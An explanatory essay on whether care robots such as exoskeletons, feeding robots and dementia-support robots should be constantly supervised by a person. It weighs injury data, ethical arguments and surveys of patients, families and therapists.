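# Should care robots be under constant human supervision?

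## What is a care robot, and what would constant supervision mean?

A care robot is a robot that gives physical, therapeutic or social help to a patient, an older person or a disabled person. Some exercise a stroke patient's hand, some feed people who cannot lift a spoon, and some remind people with dementia to take their pills. Some ethicists, clinicians and families want a therapist or carer to watch such a robot the whole time it runs. How much work that would take depends on the robot and on what counts as watching.

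### A robot in a New Hampshire home

Brian Marquis, a 59-year-old who lives in Durham, New Hampshire, has dementia and a traumatic brain injury from a 2012 car crash. Several times a day, a wheeled robot rolls into his living room and asks whether he wants to exercise. If he says yes, its screen switches to a workout video. The robot also prompts him to eat lunch and drink water, and it reminds him to wash, but only after he has walked into the bathroom. It is a Stretch 4, made by the Californian company Hello Robot, and a University of New Hampshire laboratory runs the project with federal money. The Los Angeles Times' *Robot caregiver helps aging Americans stay in their homes*, an Associated Press story from spring 2026, describes the arrangement, including the written care protocol on the couple's wall.

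His wife Brenda, who has disabilities of her own and uses a motorised wheelchair, is usually at home with him. She used to order groceries online because she was afraid to leave him for long. Now she goes to the shop or to a mahjong game and leaves him with the robot. The University of New Hampshire's *UNH Awarded $2.8 Million to Develop Robots to Care for People* describes the university's original design, in which a sensor by the pill bottle would show that a patient had missed a dose, the robot would give a spoken reminder, and after a few failed attempts it would alert a human caregiver at a distance. The newspaper story doesn't mention any such alert in the Marquis home, or anyone watching remotely while Brenda is out.

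Downs's *Novel Socially Assistive Robot for Alzheimer's and Dementia Home Care*, a poster on two other couples in the same research programme, lists the lack of round-the-clock technical support among the study's limitations. Downs also found that the robot gave frequent reminders but did not function at the level of a human caregiver. By September 2026, the university reported in *UNH's Dementia Care Robot Helping Participants Stay Independent at Home* that the system ran on its own and needed no daily maintenance.

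On its own, the robot in that apartment talks, shows videos and drives around, but does not handle objects. One of the photographs with the Associated Press' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) shows a robot bringing someone a drink, but this was during a demonstration at the university, with an engineer operating the robot from behind.

### What care robots do to a person

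The risks a supervisor would have to watch for depend mostly on what the robot does to the person.

Rehabilitation robots, or therapy robots, move, support or resist a limb so that the patient can practise movements. The ReHapticKnob, for example, is a research device for the hand and forearm. Patients strap their fingers to its handles with Velcro, then grasp or turn to identify a virtual object by feel alone, often with the hand hidden from view. Devittori, Dinacci and colleagues tried it in a Swiss clinic (*Unsupervised robot-assisted rehabilitation after stroke*, 2024). Oliver Bendel, a machine ethicist, says in an undated Futurium interview, *Help for Professional Carers*, that German and Swiss institutions use therapy robots widely, whereas robots for everyday nursing exist mainly as prototypes.

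Robear, one of those prototypes, can lift a patient and move them to another bed position, but only with a carer's support, and at the time of the interview nobody was developing it further. Feeding robots have done better, and one of them, Obi, is used about as routinely as any care robot. Its maker, DESĪN, sells it as a medical device, and Wright State University has lent Obis to students free of charge in its cafeterias. Obi is a small tabletop arm that the user controls by pressing switches. It scoops food from one of several bowls and carries the spoon to a position near the mouth that a helper has taught it.

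Socially assistive robots help through conversation, prompting or companionship, without physical handling. The Marquis robot currently does this kind of work, even though Stretch is built around an arm. It is still a pilot. Hello Robot says on its *Stretch Assist* programme page that it does not yet sell Stretch 4 for individual use, and that it brings the robot into a small number of homes with its own engineers and an occupational therapist. Co-STAR, another prototype, puts a small tabletop robot and a tablet in the home of a person with dementia and runs sessions of cognitive stimulation therapy, a structured programme of conversation, reminiscence and light puzzles.

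Other social robots are meant only to comfort people. The best known is PARO, a robotic seal that care staff use in dementia therapy. In *Robots in Assisted Living Facilities*, Trainum, Tunis and colleagues (2023) reviewed 69 studies from residential care and found PARO in 22, more than any other robot. Robots were used for company or social contact in 60 of the studies and to help staff with their work in only six. So research from care homes, at least up to early 2022 when the reviewers searched, provides little evidence about machines that lift or handle people.

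Finally, some robots monitor people. *UNH's Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing* (Sanborn, 2025) describes another household in the New Hampshire project, where a husband recovering from a hip fracture sometimes tried to get out of bed at night and the family needed an alert. This system, also a prototype, complicates any rule about supervision because it does some of the watching that the rule would assign to a person.

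### Who watches, from where, and with what power

People use "supervision" for arrangements that differ widely in who supervises, from where, and what the supervisor can do.

The supervisor may be a therapist, a nurse, a relative or a remote operator. In stroke clinics, trained staff have usually supervised. *Towards a Platform for Robot-Assisted Minimally-Supervised Therapy of Hand Function* (2021) describes constant supervision as the typical practice until then, with staff preparing the equipment, setting the patient up in the device and configuring the therapy plan. At home, the supervisor is more likely to be a relative, who knows the patient better than the clinic does but may know little about the machine.

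A supervisor can be in the room, nearby, or in another building. A 2024 review, *Robotic systems for upper-limb rehabilitation in multiple sclerosis*, describes one therapist handling several patients at once while each trains on a robot. It also describes home systems where the clinical team does only the planning and remote monitoring.

Supervisors differ in how much power they have over the robot. Some approve each action before the robot carries it out, some can only stop the robot, and some review its records afterwards. A remote observer can halt a motor or telephone a neighbour but cannot catch a man who is falling. Being near the robot does not by itself make someone a supervisor. In the Swiss trial, clinic escorts brought patients with very limited mobility to the robot and could position them in front of it, but the escorts had no training on the device, and the researchers did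 not allow them to help anyone use it.

Engineers have drawn up many scales that run from remote control to full autonomy. None has become standard, according to *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020), and the first was written for undersea vehicles. For care robots, the levels are roughly as follows.

At the least independent end of the range, a person drives the robot. For *Situated Participatory Design* (2023), researchers took an earlier model of the Stretch robot into a care facility to ask residents about a robot that could bring them a cup of water. They steered it with a gamepad, typed the sentences it spoke, and had to add three cameras because the built-in one was too poor for remote operation. A slightly more independent robot suggests what to do or say, and a person decides whether it goes ahead. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) mentions an experimenter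 who approved each reply from a language model before the robot spoke it. This is not sharply separate from supervised autonomy, in which the robot chooses its own actions and a therapist can approve, change or stop them.

The remaining levels differ in how closely anyone watches a robot that already runs by itself. Devittori and colleagues took their patients through these levels in order. In the first week, a therapist was present throughout to explain the device and the exercises. In the second week, which they call minimally supervised, the therapist stayed in the background of the same room and stepped in only when the patient asked or safety required it. The therapist then used a checklist to assess each patient's readiness, and those who passed trained unsupervised. The robot was left switched on in an open room, and no one monitored who came. A clinic could add remote supervision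 to any of these levels, so it is not a separate level.

How much a robot decides and how much people watch are separate scales. *Robotic Supervised Autonomy* (2019) defines a level at which the robot performs complex tasks as capably as a human and still requires continuous supervision. A robot can also decide little while nobody watches the patient, as when its operator is busy steering. Writers often merge the two scales. Sajay Arthanat, one of the leaders of the New Hampshire project, told Sanborn that his team puts "fully autonomous" robots into homes, whereas earlier efforts had mostly stayed in laboratories or supervised settings, as if autonomy and supervision were opposites.

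The person in control may also be the patient, as with Obi's switches. *Control Without Control* (2026) cites earlier findings that people with mobility impairments do not always want a more autonomous robot. Their preferences depend on comfort, predictability and how well the robot's behaviour fits the situation.

### Three jobs for one person

A therapist who sits with a patient and a robot usually has three roles. She watches for danger, such as a pinched finger or a patient about to fall. She leads the therapy as a facilitator, encouraging the patient to interact with the robot and keeping the session going. She also keeps the patient company. Because one person does all three, people often mix up the arguments for keeping her in the room. If patients do better when she is there, the reason may be her facilitation or company rather than her protection from harm.

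In *Co-STAR*, Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026) left a robot for a week in the homes of nine people with dementia and asked them to do one session a day. When possible, the lead researcher came on the first day to help with the first session. After that, the robot led the sessions by introducing the activity, asking questions, praising right answers and giving the correct answer after a wrong one. It stayed inside its enclosure and touched no one, and the researchers did not assign anyone to watch over it.

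Human help still mattered. The participants completed 31 sessions and missed 37. Ten were missed because no caregiver was available, which was the most common reason, and another eight because of technical failures. One woman could not make the swiping motion that unlocked the tablet. A 98-year-old man who lived alone and relied on a caregiver's support completed no sessions. On those days, the participants probably needed a few minutes of help from anyone who could work a tablet. That is a small part of the facilitator's job, and the therapy required far less than a qualified observer for the full half hour.

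A feeding robot calls for almost the opposite kind of supervision. The Obi user decides which bowl to eat from and when, so nobody has to lead a session, but a user who might choke needs somebody close by who can act. Wright State suggested that students bring a friend or a personal assistant, who would presumably also be company at lunch. People may want company even when there is no danger. In three of the studies that Trainum and colleagues reviewed, older people preferred human companionship or sessions led by a person.

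### The proposal

Constant human supervision would require a qualified person to be present whenever a care robot is in use, attending to both the robot and the patient, and able to intervene immediately.

"Qualified" rules out Brenda Marquis, unless somebody trains and certifies her. "Present" rules out the caregiver across town who would receive an alert. "Attending" rules out a therapist who is writing up notes at the other end of the room. The second week of the Swiss trial is a borderline case, because whether the therapist in the background was attending depends on how closely they were following.

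Because the rule would apply whenever a robot is in use, the staff time it requires depends on how long that is. A session on the ReHapticKnob was planned for 45 minutes, which a therapist can sit through. The robot in Durham waits on its charger for much of the day and starts up when the clock or a sensor triggers a prompt, so someone would have to be there for most of the day to supervise all of its use. Brenda Marquis turned to robotics because she could not recruit enough home care workers, and the rule would still require her to find one. In stroke clinics, by contrast, the rule would mostly preserve what staff have traditionally done.

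People often use the same term for a much weaker demand, that a human must remain responsible for what the robot does. Bendel holds that moral responsibility always lies with humans, but adds that it can be hard to establish which ones, because hundreds of people may have helped make and operate one robot. Legal definitions aside, this demand is about who answers for harm, which someone can do without having been in the room.

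In its *Instructions for Use* (2016) for the feeding robot Obi, DESĪN makes users and their caregivers responsible for having a qualified clinician assess whether the person can operate the robot safely. The clinician sets "the amount of supervision required during use (if any)" based on the person's chewing, swallowing and risk of choking. A clinician who decides that a patient who swallows without trouble needs no supervision takes responsibility for that judgement. Under a rule of constant supervision, the same patient could not use the robot to eat alone.

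## Why require a person to be present at all times?

People who want constant supervision worry that a robot will injure the patient, misjudge her condition, or carry on when she cannot object. They also worry that she will lose human company and that nobody will answer for what the machine does. Any of these is a reason to involve a person at some point in the treatment. But they justify keeping someone in the room the whole time only if that person can do something that nobody could do beforehand, afterwards or from a distance.

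### Physical harm

A motor strong enough to move a paralysed leg can also injure it, and someone standing beside the machine could switch it off if that began to happen. The best evidence on this argument comes from robots that train patients to walk, which grip their legs or feet and may carry much of their weight.

Bessler, Prange-Lasonder and colleagues (2020), in *Occurrence and Type of Adverse Events*, reviewed 50 studies of stationary gait robots, which support the patient in a harness and move her legs through a walking pattern on a treadmill or moving footplates. The studies covered 985 people, all but 14 of them patients. Eighteen studies reported adverse events, more than 169 in total, affecting between 8% and 13% of all participants. More than half were injuries to, or discomfort in, the skin and the tissue under it, mostly from cuffs, straps and the harness. Another 40 affected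 muscles, joints or bones, and 21 were reactions such as dizziness or a change in blood pressure. The reviewers rated three events as severe: an open skin wound, a damaged tendon and a broken shinbone.

These totals are rough. One survey of children and adolescents supplied 47 of the events. Another 57 came from 22 people who trained on one machine, the LokoHelp, probably because the researchers there recorded every small complaint. The reviewers also left out studies that did not mention adverse events. More importantly for the question of supervision, the review cannot show how many injuries therapists prevented. Professionals normally oversee training on these machines, so the review mostly counts injuries that happened with a therapist present, and it has no comparison group that trained alone.

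Wearable exoskeletons, motorised leg braces that let a paralysed person walk across an open floor, add the danger of falling. *Domestic Use of the Exoskeleton for Gait Training* cites a pooled analysis of 111 patients with rates of 4.4% for falls and 3.4% for fractures. Such figures need careful reading, because *Risk management and regulations for lower limb medical exoskeletons* (He, Eguren and colleagues, 2017) notes that critics challenged one earlier safety review for including the same patients more than once. *Systematic review on wearable lower-limb exoskeletons for gait training in neuromuscular impairments* also reports that only 36 of 87 studies gave any information on adverse effects.

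The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, also collects reports of harm. The FDA's *TPLC* listing for powered exoskeletons has 17 reports from 2021 to 2025, with nine entries for fractures. One report can contain several entries, and the FDA does not give the number of users, so nobody can calculate a rate from these counts.

Safety looks better in some individual trials. *Multicentric investigation on the safety, feasibility and usability*, a trial of the ABLE exoskeleton, recorded 81 adverse events in 242 sessions, but the assessors attributed only eight to the device, and nobody fell or broke a bone. *Randomized, crossover clinical trial on the safety, feasibility, and usability* compared the same exoskeleton with ordinary leg braces over 100 sessions each, and recorded 17 adverse events with the exoskeleton and 31 with the braces.

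*Relevance of hazards in exoskeleton applications* reproduces the FDA's list of nine exoskeleton risks. Of the risks on that list, a bystander who reacted quickly might stop a fall or an unintended movement, but could do little about pressure sores, premature battery failure or electrical interference at the moment they occurred.

The risk of falls is the strongest reason to require a person to be present. In every study that *Gait speed using powered robotic exoskeletons after spinal cord injury* covers, the researchers either guarded the patient closely or used an overhead tether. In one study, the tether caught three people. Two of them fell a total of three times because of programming errors, and the third fell more than ten times because of faulty crutches. A strong assistant might have caught them too, but an assistant can get tired or look away. Tethers also have drawbacks, since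 the harness in stationary robots accounted for more than 50 of the complaints that Bessler and colleagues counted. At home there is usually no tether, and somebody within arm's reach may be the only protection.

A person who is present can also help if a patient has autonomic dysreflexia, a sudden and dangerous rise in blood pressure that affects some people with spinal cord injuries. One patient in the review by Bessler and colleagues had an episode 20 minutes into their tenth session. A clinic that supervised only the first week could have missed it. The reviewers recommend closely monitoring blood pressure in patients at risk. A cuff with an alarm could do part of this, but somebody would still need to be near enough to respond.

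Fractures are different because an observer would have seen nothing to stop in any of the following sessions. He and colleagues describe a user with a spinal cord injury who finished a supervised session in Rex, a self-balancing exoskeleton. The user noticed swelling in the ankles and knees that evening, and X-rays the next day showed fractures in both legs. In a trial with 161 veterans, Spungen, Dematt and colleagues (2024), in *Exoskeletal-Assisted Walking in Veterans With Paralysis*, report that two people broke a heel bone, without falling, as they first stood and stepped in the device. The radiology reports suggested older, undiagnosed fractures, so the team added foot X-rays to its screening, which helped the veterans more than another observer could have. No further device-related fractures occurred. *Locomotor training using an overground robotic exoskeleton in long-term manual wheelchair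 users* describes another participant with fractures in both heels after three sessions, again without a fall.

Skin injuries develop under a cuff, where nobody can see them until it comes off. *Clinical Application of Wearable Devices in Stroke Rehabilitation*, a review of 38 studies, found that mild problems such as pressure marks and muscle fatigue appeared mostly when patients first wore a device or when training became more intense, and that staff could usually fix them by adjusting the device or the programme. That calls for a qualified person at the fitting, a skin check afterwards, and more attention whenever the training changes.

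The same review found that devices for the arm and hand rarely caused serious harm. A seated patient with her fingers in a ReHapticKnob cannot fall the way a walking patient can. The risk of injury is therefore a reason to keep a person within reach of someone who walks untethered in an exoskeleton, but it is a weaker reason when the patient is seated and the forces are smaller. Even for walking, Spungen and colleagues want engineers to add safety features that would reduce or remove the need for the trained companion each of their participants had to have.

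### Misjudging the patient

A robot acts on what its sensors register, and they capture only part of a patient's condition. Developers of robot therapy for autistic children concede that their robots can misread a child and choose the wrong response. Their solution is supervised autonomy, in which a therapist can overrule the robot.

Walking robots can also misread a person's movements. He et al. describe a prototype of the Ekso exoskeleton, apparently the one in the tethered trial, whose crutches had contact sensors that helped to trigger each step. The sensors malfunctioned so often that later versions did not use them.

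Therapists also notice things the robot cannot detect. In the locomotor training study, one participant had not told the researchers about an old ligament tear, and in the tenth session the knee bent severely backwards. The team blocked the last few degrees of movement, which solved the problem. In the multicentre ABLE trial, three people's blood pressure dropped at the start of a session or as they stood up, and clinicians changed the medication of two of them before the next session. Somebody had to notice these problems at the time, but the decisions that solved them were about later sessions, and a clinician with a good enough report could have made them from another building.

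A person in the room can also misjudge the patient. The Rex user who broke both legs had a supervisor. The manufacturer thought that osteoporosis, a muscle spasm and a pair of ankle braces had probably contributed. The braces stiffened the ankles, leaving the user without the range of movement the device required. He et al. attributed the injury to poorly trained physiotherapists, unclear criteria for who could use the device, and a lack of safeguards for unsecured joints. If they are right, the supervisor did not know enough about the machine, and a relative at home would usually know even less.

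The value of constant presence also depends on how quickly an error causes harm. If a conversational robot asks a person with dementia a badly chosen question, a therapist who reads the record the next day can change the programme. Most onlookers would react too late to stop an exoskeleton from swinging a leg into an obstacle, so the protection has to be built into the machine. ReWalk, the exoskeleton in the veterans' trial, sounds an alert when a leg meets too much resistance and returns the leg to a standing position. A watching therapist is most useful for errors that build up over minutes, such as a robot that keeps prompting a distressed child or sets harder and harder exercises for a patient who is tiring. Even then, the therapist has to notice the error, and people who watch a mostly reliable machine are not always attentive.

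### Patients who cannot object

Most of the evidence on injuries depends on patients reporting them. Bessler and colleagues found that studies detected adverse events largely through patients' reports, and that few carried out medical checks around each session. Exoskeleton researchers also tend to exclude people with cognitive problems. Of the 28 registered trials that He and colleagues examined, 18 had exclusion criteria related to mental state, and some required a minimum score on a standard test of memory and reasoning. The injury figures are therefore a poor guide to what would happen to someone who cannot describe pain.

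A young child may not know that she is allowed to refuse. A person with dementia may fail to find the stop button, or may forget by evening that the strap hurt. The usual safeguards, a button and an instruction to call for help, are nearly useless for such patients. Paralysis can also leave some mentally competent adults without the feeling that would have warned them of an injury, as with the Rex user, who learned of the fractures from the swelling.

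*The Crying Shame of Robot Nannies* (2010), by the robotics researchers Noel and Amanda Sharkey, describes an imagined robot that takes doughnuts away from a child to stop her becoming obese. The robot may be right about the doughnuts, but the child has nobody to appeal to. However, the Sharkeys mainly object to robots that look after children full-time, and part-time use worries them much less. A half-hour game with a therapy robot while a parent cooks in the next room is very different from full-time care.

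There is also good reason to doubt that a human presence makes a vulnerable person safe. Amanda Sharkey pointed out in 2014 that robots do not become tired, stressed or overworked, and so do not treat older people with the rudeness that sometimes follows. A confused resident alone with an impatient carer is also in no position to object, yet few people would demand a second carer to watch the first. However, a human carer can usually recognise fear in a face without anyone having planned for it, whereas a robot responds only to the signs its designers equipped it to detect.

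This argument comes closest to justifying constant presence, at least when the patient cannot object and the robot can grip, push or trap her. But she needs somebody who can tell when she is frightened or in pain, and a parent or regular carer may do that better than the supervisor the rule requires, a therapist who is trained to use the robot but may have only recently met her. The need is weaker for a robot that only talks, like Brian Marquis's, because it cannot physically force the patient to do anything.

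### Human company

The philosophers Robert and Linda Sparrow argue in *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006) that robots cannot meet older people's social and emotional needs, and that using robots as carers would harm older people's wellbeing by reducing their human contact. When staff are scarce, a robot looks better than nothing, and the Sharkeys fear that this reasoning will spread robots into places that really need more staff and better regulation.

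In *How concerned should we be about ‘carebots’?*, Emmer De Albuquerque Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI similarly warns that people may lose access to compassionate human support if governments and care providers rely on technology to solve a shortage of carers without also investing in people.

These arguments are about staffing. A care home could post an attendant beside every robot and still leave its residents lonely if the attendants spent their time watching the robots. It could also let the robots run unsupervised and have staff spend the saved hours talking with residents, although the Sparrows would doubt that a home would use the time this way.

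Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe (2015), in *When Should We Use Care Robots?*, offer the most developed reply. They think there is no general answer about robots and human care, because the answer depends on what each care activity is for. An activity is "goal-directed" when it is done for a result outside itself, as with surgery or driving to work. It is "practice-oriented" when much of its point is in doing it, as with sport or an evening with friends. Most activities have both kinds of point. In their view, a robot may take over the goal-directed part of an activity as long as it does not also take over the practice-oriented part.

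Their main example is lifting a patient out of bed. This can be described as raising her at a safe angle and speed and putting her down in a wheelchair, which a machine might do as well as a nurse, or better. It can also be described as an occasion when the patient is vulnerable and learns to trust the nurse, who makes eye contact, talks to her and checks her physical and neurological condition. That trust matters later, when the nurse needs the patient to be honest about her symptoms or to take her medication.

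Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe regard both descriptions as legitimate and would leave the choice to the patient. One older person may want a machine that gets her up without anybody's help, and another may reasonably refuse even a safer machine because she values human contact. A nursing home cannot satisfy every preference, though, and the argument covers only mentally competent people, so it does not settle what to do for somebody with advanced dementia. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe also insist that society make sure people who want a human carer can still have one, because economic pressure may lead institutions that have bought robots to use them on everyone.

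Neither description gives much support for requiring an observer. If the patient sees lifting as transport, she may want nobody there, and the rule would take that option from her. If she sees it as a meeting with another person, she needs someone whose attention is on her, and a supervisor busy checking the hoist is a poor substitute. If the robot takes the weight, a nurse might well be better company than one straining to lift. That is a good reason for the nurse to be there, but she doesn't need to supervise the robot.

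Dividing care up like this could leave a resident with very little human contact each day. Almost any task has some part that looks purely practical, and a manager could hand those parts to robots one at a time, with each step seeming harmless. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe partly guard against this by requiring the nurse to stay connected to the whole activity. Their second example, in which the practical part happens behind a closed door, shows what that connection might look like and is directly relevant to responsibility.

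### Answering for the treatment

A robot cannot be blamed, apologise or lose its licence, so a person has to answer for the treatment it gives. Nobody can fairly answer for events they knew nothing about and could not influence. It therefore seems natural to require that person to be in the room.

The second example concerns children with cancer, whose urine the hospital tests for toxins from chemotherapy. The toxins can pass through a nurse's skin, and nurses often have no time to put on protective clothing. Van Wynsberghe proposed a robot, the "wee-bot", to collect the samples. It travels to the patient's room by itself and waits until a nurse confirms that she is there. It goes into the bathroom alone, takes the sample from the toilet or a waste bin without touching the child, and returns to the nurse, who confirms her presence again. The robot signals that it has the sample, and she decides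 whether to send it to the laboratory or have the robot analyze it. She remains responsible for making sure the result reaches the cancer specialist.

The nurse never watches the wee-bot take the sample. She is still responsible for it because the robot cannot start without her, she knows when it has finished, and she decides what to do next. This is less than constant supervision but more than nominal responsibility, since she has to be outside the door at two specific moments. The wee-bot was only a hypothetical design when Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe wrote about it, so it gives no evidence of how real nurses would behave. A busy nurse might confirm her presence out of habit and feel no more responsible than before.

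The example is also convenient because little can go wrong for the child while the robot is in the bathroom. When a robot holds the patient, the person responsible may need to intervene partway through, so she has to be close. But she has to be there because of the danger. If responsibility were the only reason, she could decide beforehand that the patient can safely train alone, just as a clinician may decide that an Obi user can safely eat alone.

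Having someone in the room does not settle who is responsible for an injury. The Rex injury raised questions about the physiotherapists who ran the session, whoever had trained them, and the company that decided which patients were suitable. Requiring constant presence could make blame less fair, because the person standing nearest is the easiest to blame, even for a fault she had no way to see.

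Whoever is responsible for the treatment also has to learn of any injury and report it, so that others can prevent the next one. The veterans' trial researchers, for example, changed their screening after two fractures. Reporting is less assured in ordinary use. When Bessler and colleagues wrote in 2020, American rules required manufacturers and healthcare institutions to report serious adverse events, but did not require individual clinicians or consumers to do so. A family companion could therefore have watched an entire session at home, seen an injury, and told nobody outside the house.

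## Does supervision reassure patients, families and therapists?

Supervision may make people more comfortable with a care robot even if it never prevents an injury. The reassurance value of supervision is the confidence people gain from knowing that a human is in charge. Surveys and interviews suggest that people want this confidence, but many would be satisfied with much less than a qualified person watching constantly.

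### Autism therapy

The claim that supervision builds trust comes largely from research on autism. DREAM, a project funded by the European Commission, developed therapy in which a small humanoid robot called NAO practises social skills with a child. Its researchers surveyed people concerned with autism therapy and concluded in 2016 that robots should not replace therapists. They recommended supervised autonomy because it was likely to create more trust and improve the therapy.

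One of the project's survey questions was "Is it ethically acceptable that social robots are used in healthcare?", and 85% of respondents agreed. The question is too vague, as a critic later complained. Someone who agrees may be picturing a robot that delivers meals to hospital wards. The question also doesn't mention supervision, so the result doesn't show whether people would trust a supervised robot more. The conclusion about trust is a prediction. To test it, researchers would have to offer the same robot to some families with a supervisor and to others without one, then compare how the families felt about it.

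*Robot Enhanced Therapy for Children with Autism Disorders* (Peca, Coeckelbergh and colleagues, 2016) cites survey figures that seem more relevant. In an earlier survey by Costescu and David, 54.2% of parents agreed that social robots could enhance therapy and diagnosis. Only 29.2% agreed with using social robots to take care of children, while 37.4% disagreed and 33% had no view either way. Peca and her co-authors infer that people accept robots as a therapist's tools but worry about robots working when the therapist is absent.

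The survey's wording doesn't fully support that inference. "Taking care of children" sounds like babysitting, and a parent could reject a robot babysitter but happily leave a ten-year-old to practise greetings with a robot for half an hour. In a 2012 survey of almost 27,000 people across the European Union, respondents similarly had a generally positive view of robots but strongly opposed having one look after their own child or elderly parent. Neither survey shows how many of those who objected would have changed their minds if a therapist had been in the room.

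Peca's team also ran a survey, recruiting people in five countries through autism organisations, social media and lists of past research participants. Parents were slightly less willing to accept robots in autism therapy than people with no involvement in autism. The difference was small, and the sample was too young, highly educated and female to represent the public. Still, clinics need parents' consent, and the researchers suggest that parents may feel more responsible for their child or fear that a robot will isolate the child. Respondents with experience of robots were more accepting, although people who already like robots are probably more likely to seek them out.

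Frenkel, Kirst and colleagues (2025) argue that weaknesses in earlier studies leave it unclear how far people accept robot therapy for autistic children. So they asked 123 carers, professionals and autistic adults about using Pepper, a humanoid robot with a screen on its chest, to teach children to recognise and regulate emotions, and compared it with therapy on a tablet. The tablet is a useful control because people enthusiastic about any new technology would rate both highly. But comparing two machines can't isolate what a supervisor adds.

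Being able to control a robot did not by itself reassure eight autism therapists in Michigan, who also wanted to see what it was doing. They programmed a Pepper to teach emotions and then controlled it in sessions with a child. A virtual reality headset let them direct its speech and movements in real time, but they couldn't see whether it was moving as they intended, which made them distrust it. They had more confidence in a desktop program that displayed the robot's posture and repeated prepared movements consistently.

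### Stroke patients and their carers

For *A Socially Assistive Robot for Stroke Patients* (2022), Dembovski, Amitai and Levy-Tzedek held focus groups in Israel with 11 stroke patients and 12 informal carers, all but one of them spouses. The participants watched a two-minute video of healthy people exercising with the robot Pepper, which gave instructions and praise as they picked up and arranged cups, keys and other objects. Seven patients said they would want to practise with it during their rehabilitation, three would not, and one abstained. All 12 carers wanted their relative to try it.

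Of the 11 patients, three said another person should be present until they had learned to operate the system, and three said someone had to be there to help for at least the first few sessions. These groups may overlap, so the total is between three and six. Three of the carers also wanted someone there for the first sessions.

The participants wanted someone to teach them how to use the robot, but constant supervision would keep that person in the room long after the lesson was over. One carer looked forward to leaving her husband with Pepper for 40 minutes and coming back to see what he had done. Another hoped the robot would take over instructing her husband, because her involvement in his exercises caused so much anger between them. If either woman had to supervise the robot, she would lose the benefit she wanted from it. Five patients thought the robot could supervise them by making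 them stick to their exercises.

Participants were firmer that the robot should supplement treatment by people and not replace it. Seven of the patients and eight of the carers said this. One patient wanted "Human first and Pepper later, [and] not at the same time!" These people were defending their hours with a therapist, so their answers aren't evidence of support for supervision.

The groups were small and came from a single charity. Five carers said it was hard to judge the system from the video, which did not show anyone with a disability struggling to follow an instruction. Dembovski and colleagues also suspect that the carers worried too much about technology. In an earlier study of the same system, ten patients used it for 15 sessions over five to seven weeks. When asked whether they had been able to control it, they gave it an average of 4.8 out of 5.

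### Professionals

Therapists disagree about how much supervision a rehabilitation robot needs. Li, Tyson and Weightman (2021), in *Professionals' Views and Experiences of Using Rehabilitation Robotics With Stroke Survivors*, surveyed 100 professionals, mostly British physiotherapists and occupational therapists. Some were content for assistants or relatives to supervise, or for patients to train alone. Others thought qualified staff had to supervise directly. One wrote that the robot "requires a qualified person with the patient", while another valued it because patients could practise without using the therapist's time. Li and colleagues do not count how many held each view.

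Respondents raised supervision as a concern 16 times in their written answers, far less often than cost, which they mentioned 103 times. Twelve of the 16 mentions came from people who had never used a rehabilitation robot, who made up 63 of the 100 respondents. Relative to group size, they raised it somewhat less than twice as often as experienced users did, but the numbers are so small that the difference could easily be due to chance.

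Therapists know better than most people what can go wrong in a session, but fear for their profession can also give them a reason to favour supervision, apart from patients' safety. Fourteen comments concerned robots that might replace therapists or leave them with less skill or authority. Therapists with these fears may still be right about safety, but their professional interest is another reason to look at injuries as well as opinions.

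Several respondents pointed out that qualified staff would have to prescribe the robot, set it up, solve problems and oversee the patient's progress whether or not anyone watched the sessions. Li and colleagues also think professionals would prescribe home robots more confidently if the systems offered remote monitoring and supervision. Many therapists, then, are probably reassured more by knowing how the patient is getting on than by being in the same room.

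In hospitals, too, people want humans involved in ways that have little to do with watching the robot. The healthcare providers in *Social Robot Interactions in a Pediatric Hospital Setting* (2025) wanted developers to consult them throughout the design of robots for children, to make the robots acceptable and minimise harm. Such consultation happens largely before a child meets the robot. Leoste, Rakić and colleagues studied a robot in a children's hospital for their preprint *Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction*. They found that successful use depended on local mediation and how well the robot fitted into the organisation, as well as on the technology. A nurse can facilitate by introducing a robot to a nervous family, then leave once they are comfortable.

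### Feeling safe and being safe

None of this shows that supervision lowers risk. Survey respondents report what they would like or expect, often about a robot they have never used. Even if many parents say they would feel better with a therapist present, their answers don't show how often the therapist would reach the stop button in time. To find out whether supervision prevents harm, researchers would need to count adverse events among similar patients who train with and without a supervisor.

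Safety measures can also work without reassuring anyone. A man standing up in an exoskeleton for the first time would probably take more comfort from the person beside him than from the foot X-rays he had beforehand.

That comfort still matters because it affects whether people agree to treatment. A patient who is frightened of being alone with a robot may refuse it, or may agree only to avoid disappointing her doctor. If a companion would help her decide more calmly, the clinic has a good reason to provide one, even if the robot is harmless. A worried spouse could also lead a patient to stop treatment, since two of the stroke patients in the Israeli groups said that their motivation would depend on support from family and friends.

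Reassurance may matter less once treatment is under way. Dembovski and colleagues interviewed nine of the patients who had used their system for several weeks, and found that their motivation to continue depended mainly on whether they thought it was improving their function. A supervisor would not keep them exercising with a robot they considered useless. The sample was small, and patients who hated the robot may have quit before the interviews. But the finding fits with the focus groups' request for help at the beginning. Patients who have trained both with and without a therapist, like those in the Swiss trial, can judge the value of supervision better than people who have watched a video.

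Reassurance is a good reason to offer supervision to anyone who wants it, for as long as they want it, but not to impose it on everyone, because a patient who is already confident gains no reassurance from it.

### Trusting the robot too much

Some people may already trust care robots too much. *Overtrust of Pediatric Health-Care Robots* (Borenstein, Wagner and Howard, 2018) defines overtrust as accepting a risk because one believes a robot can do something it can't, or accepting too much risk because one expects the robot to reduce it. The paper gives the example of a parent who lets a child climb a jungle gym in an exoskeleton, expecting the device to protect the child from a fall when it has no such function.

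In January 2017, three researchers surveyed 97 parents of children with movement disabilities. They asked how much the parents would trust their child "to handle a risky situation, such as climbing stairs" while the child wore an exoskeleton. About 53% would typically trust the child and 9% would do so completely. Another 22% would trust the child but had some concern, 12% were somewhat concerned, and 4% were very concerned. Asked what the child would probably try to do in the device, 59 parents chose running, 27 climbing and 16 jumping. *A Case Study in Caregiver Overtrust of Pediatric Healthcare Robots*, an extended abstract on the same survey, concludes that overtrust appears to be likely.

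The question was about parents' trust in their child, as the researchers acknowledge, so the 62% is not a reliable measure of how many parents overtrust robots. A parent who trusts a cautious 12-year-old to stay off the stairs could give the same answer as one who thinks the exoskeleton will keep her from falling. The right amount of trust also depends on the model. Ekso's manufacturer warns against using its exoskeletons on stairs, whereas ReWalk's makers designed theirs to climb them, although that function was not available in the United States.

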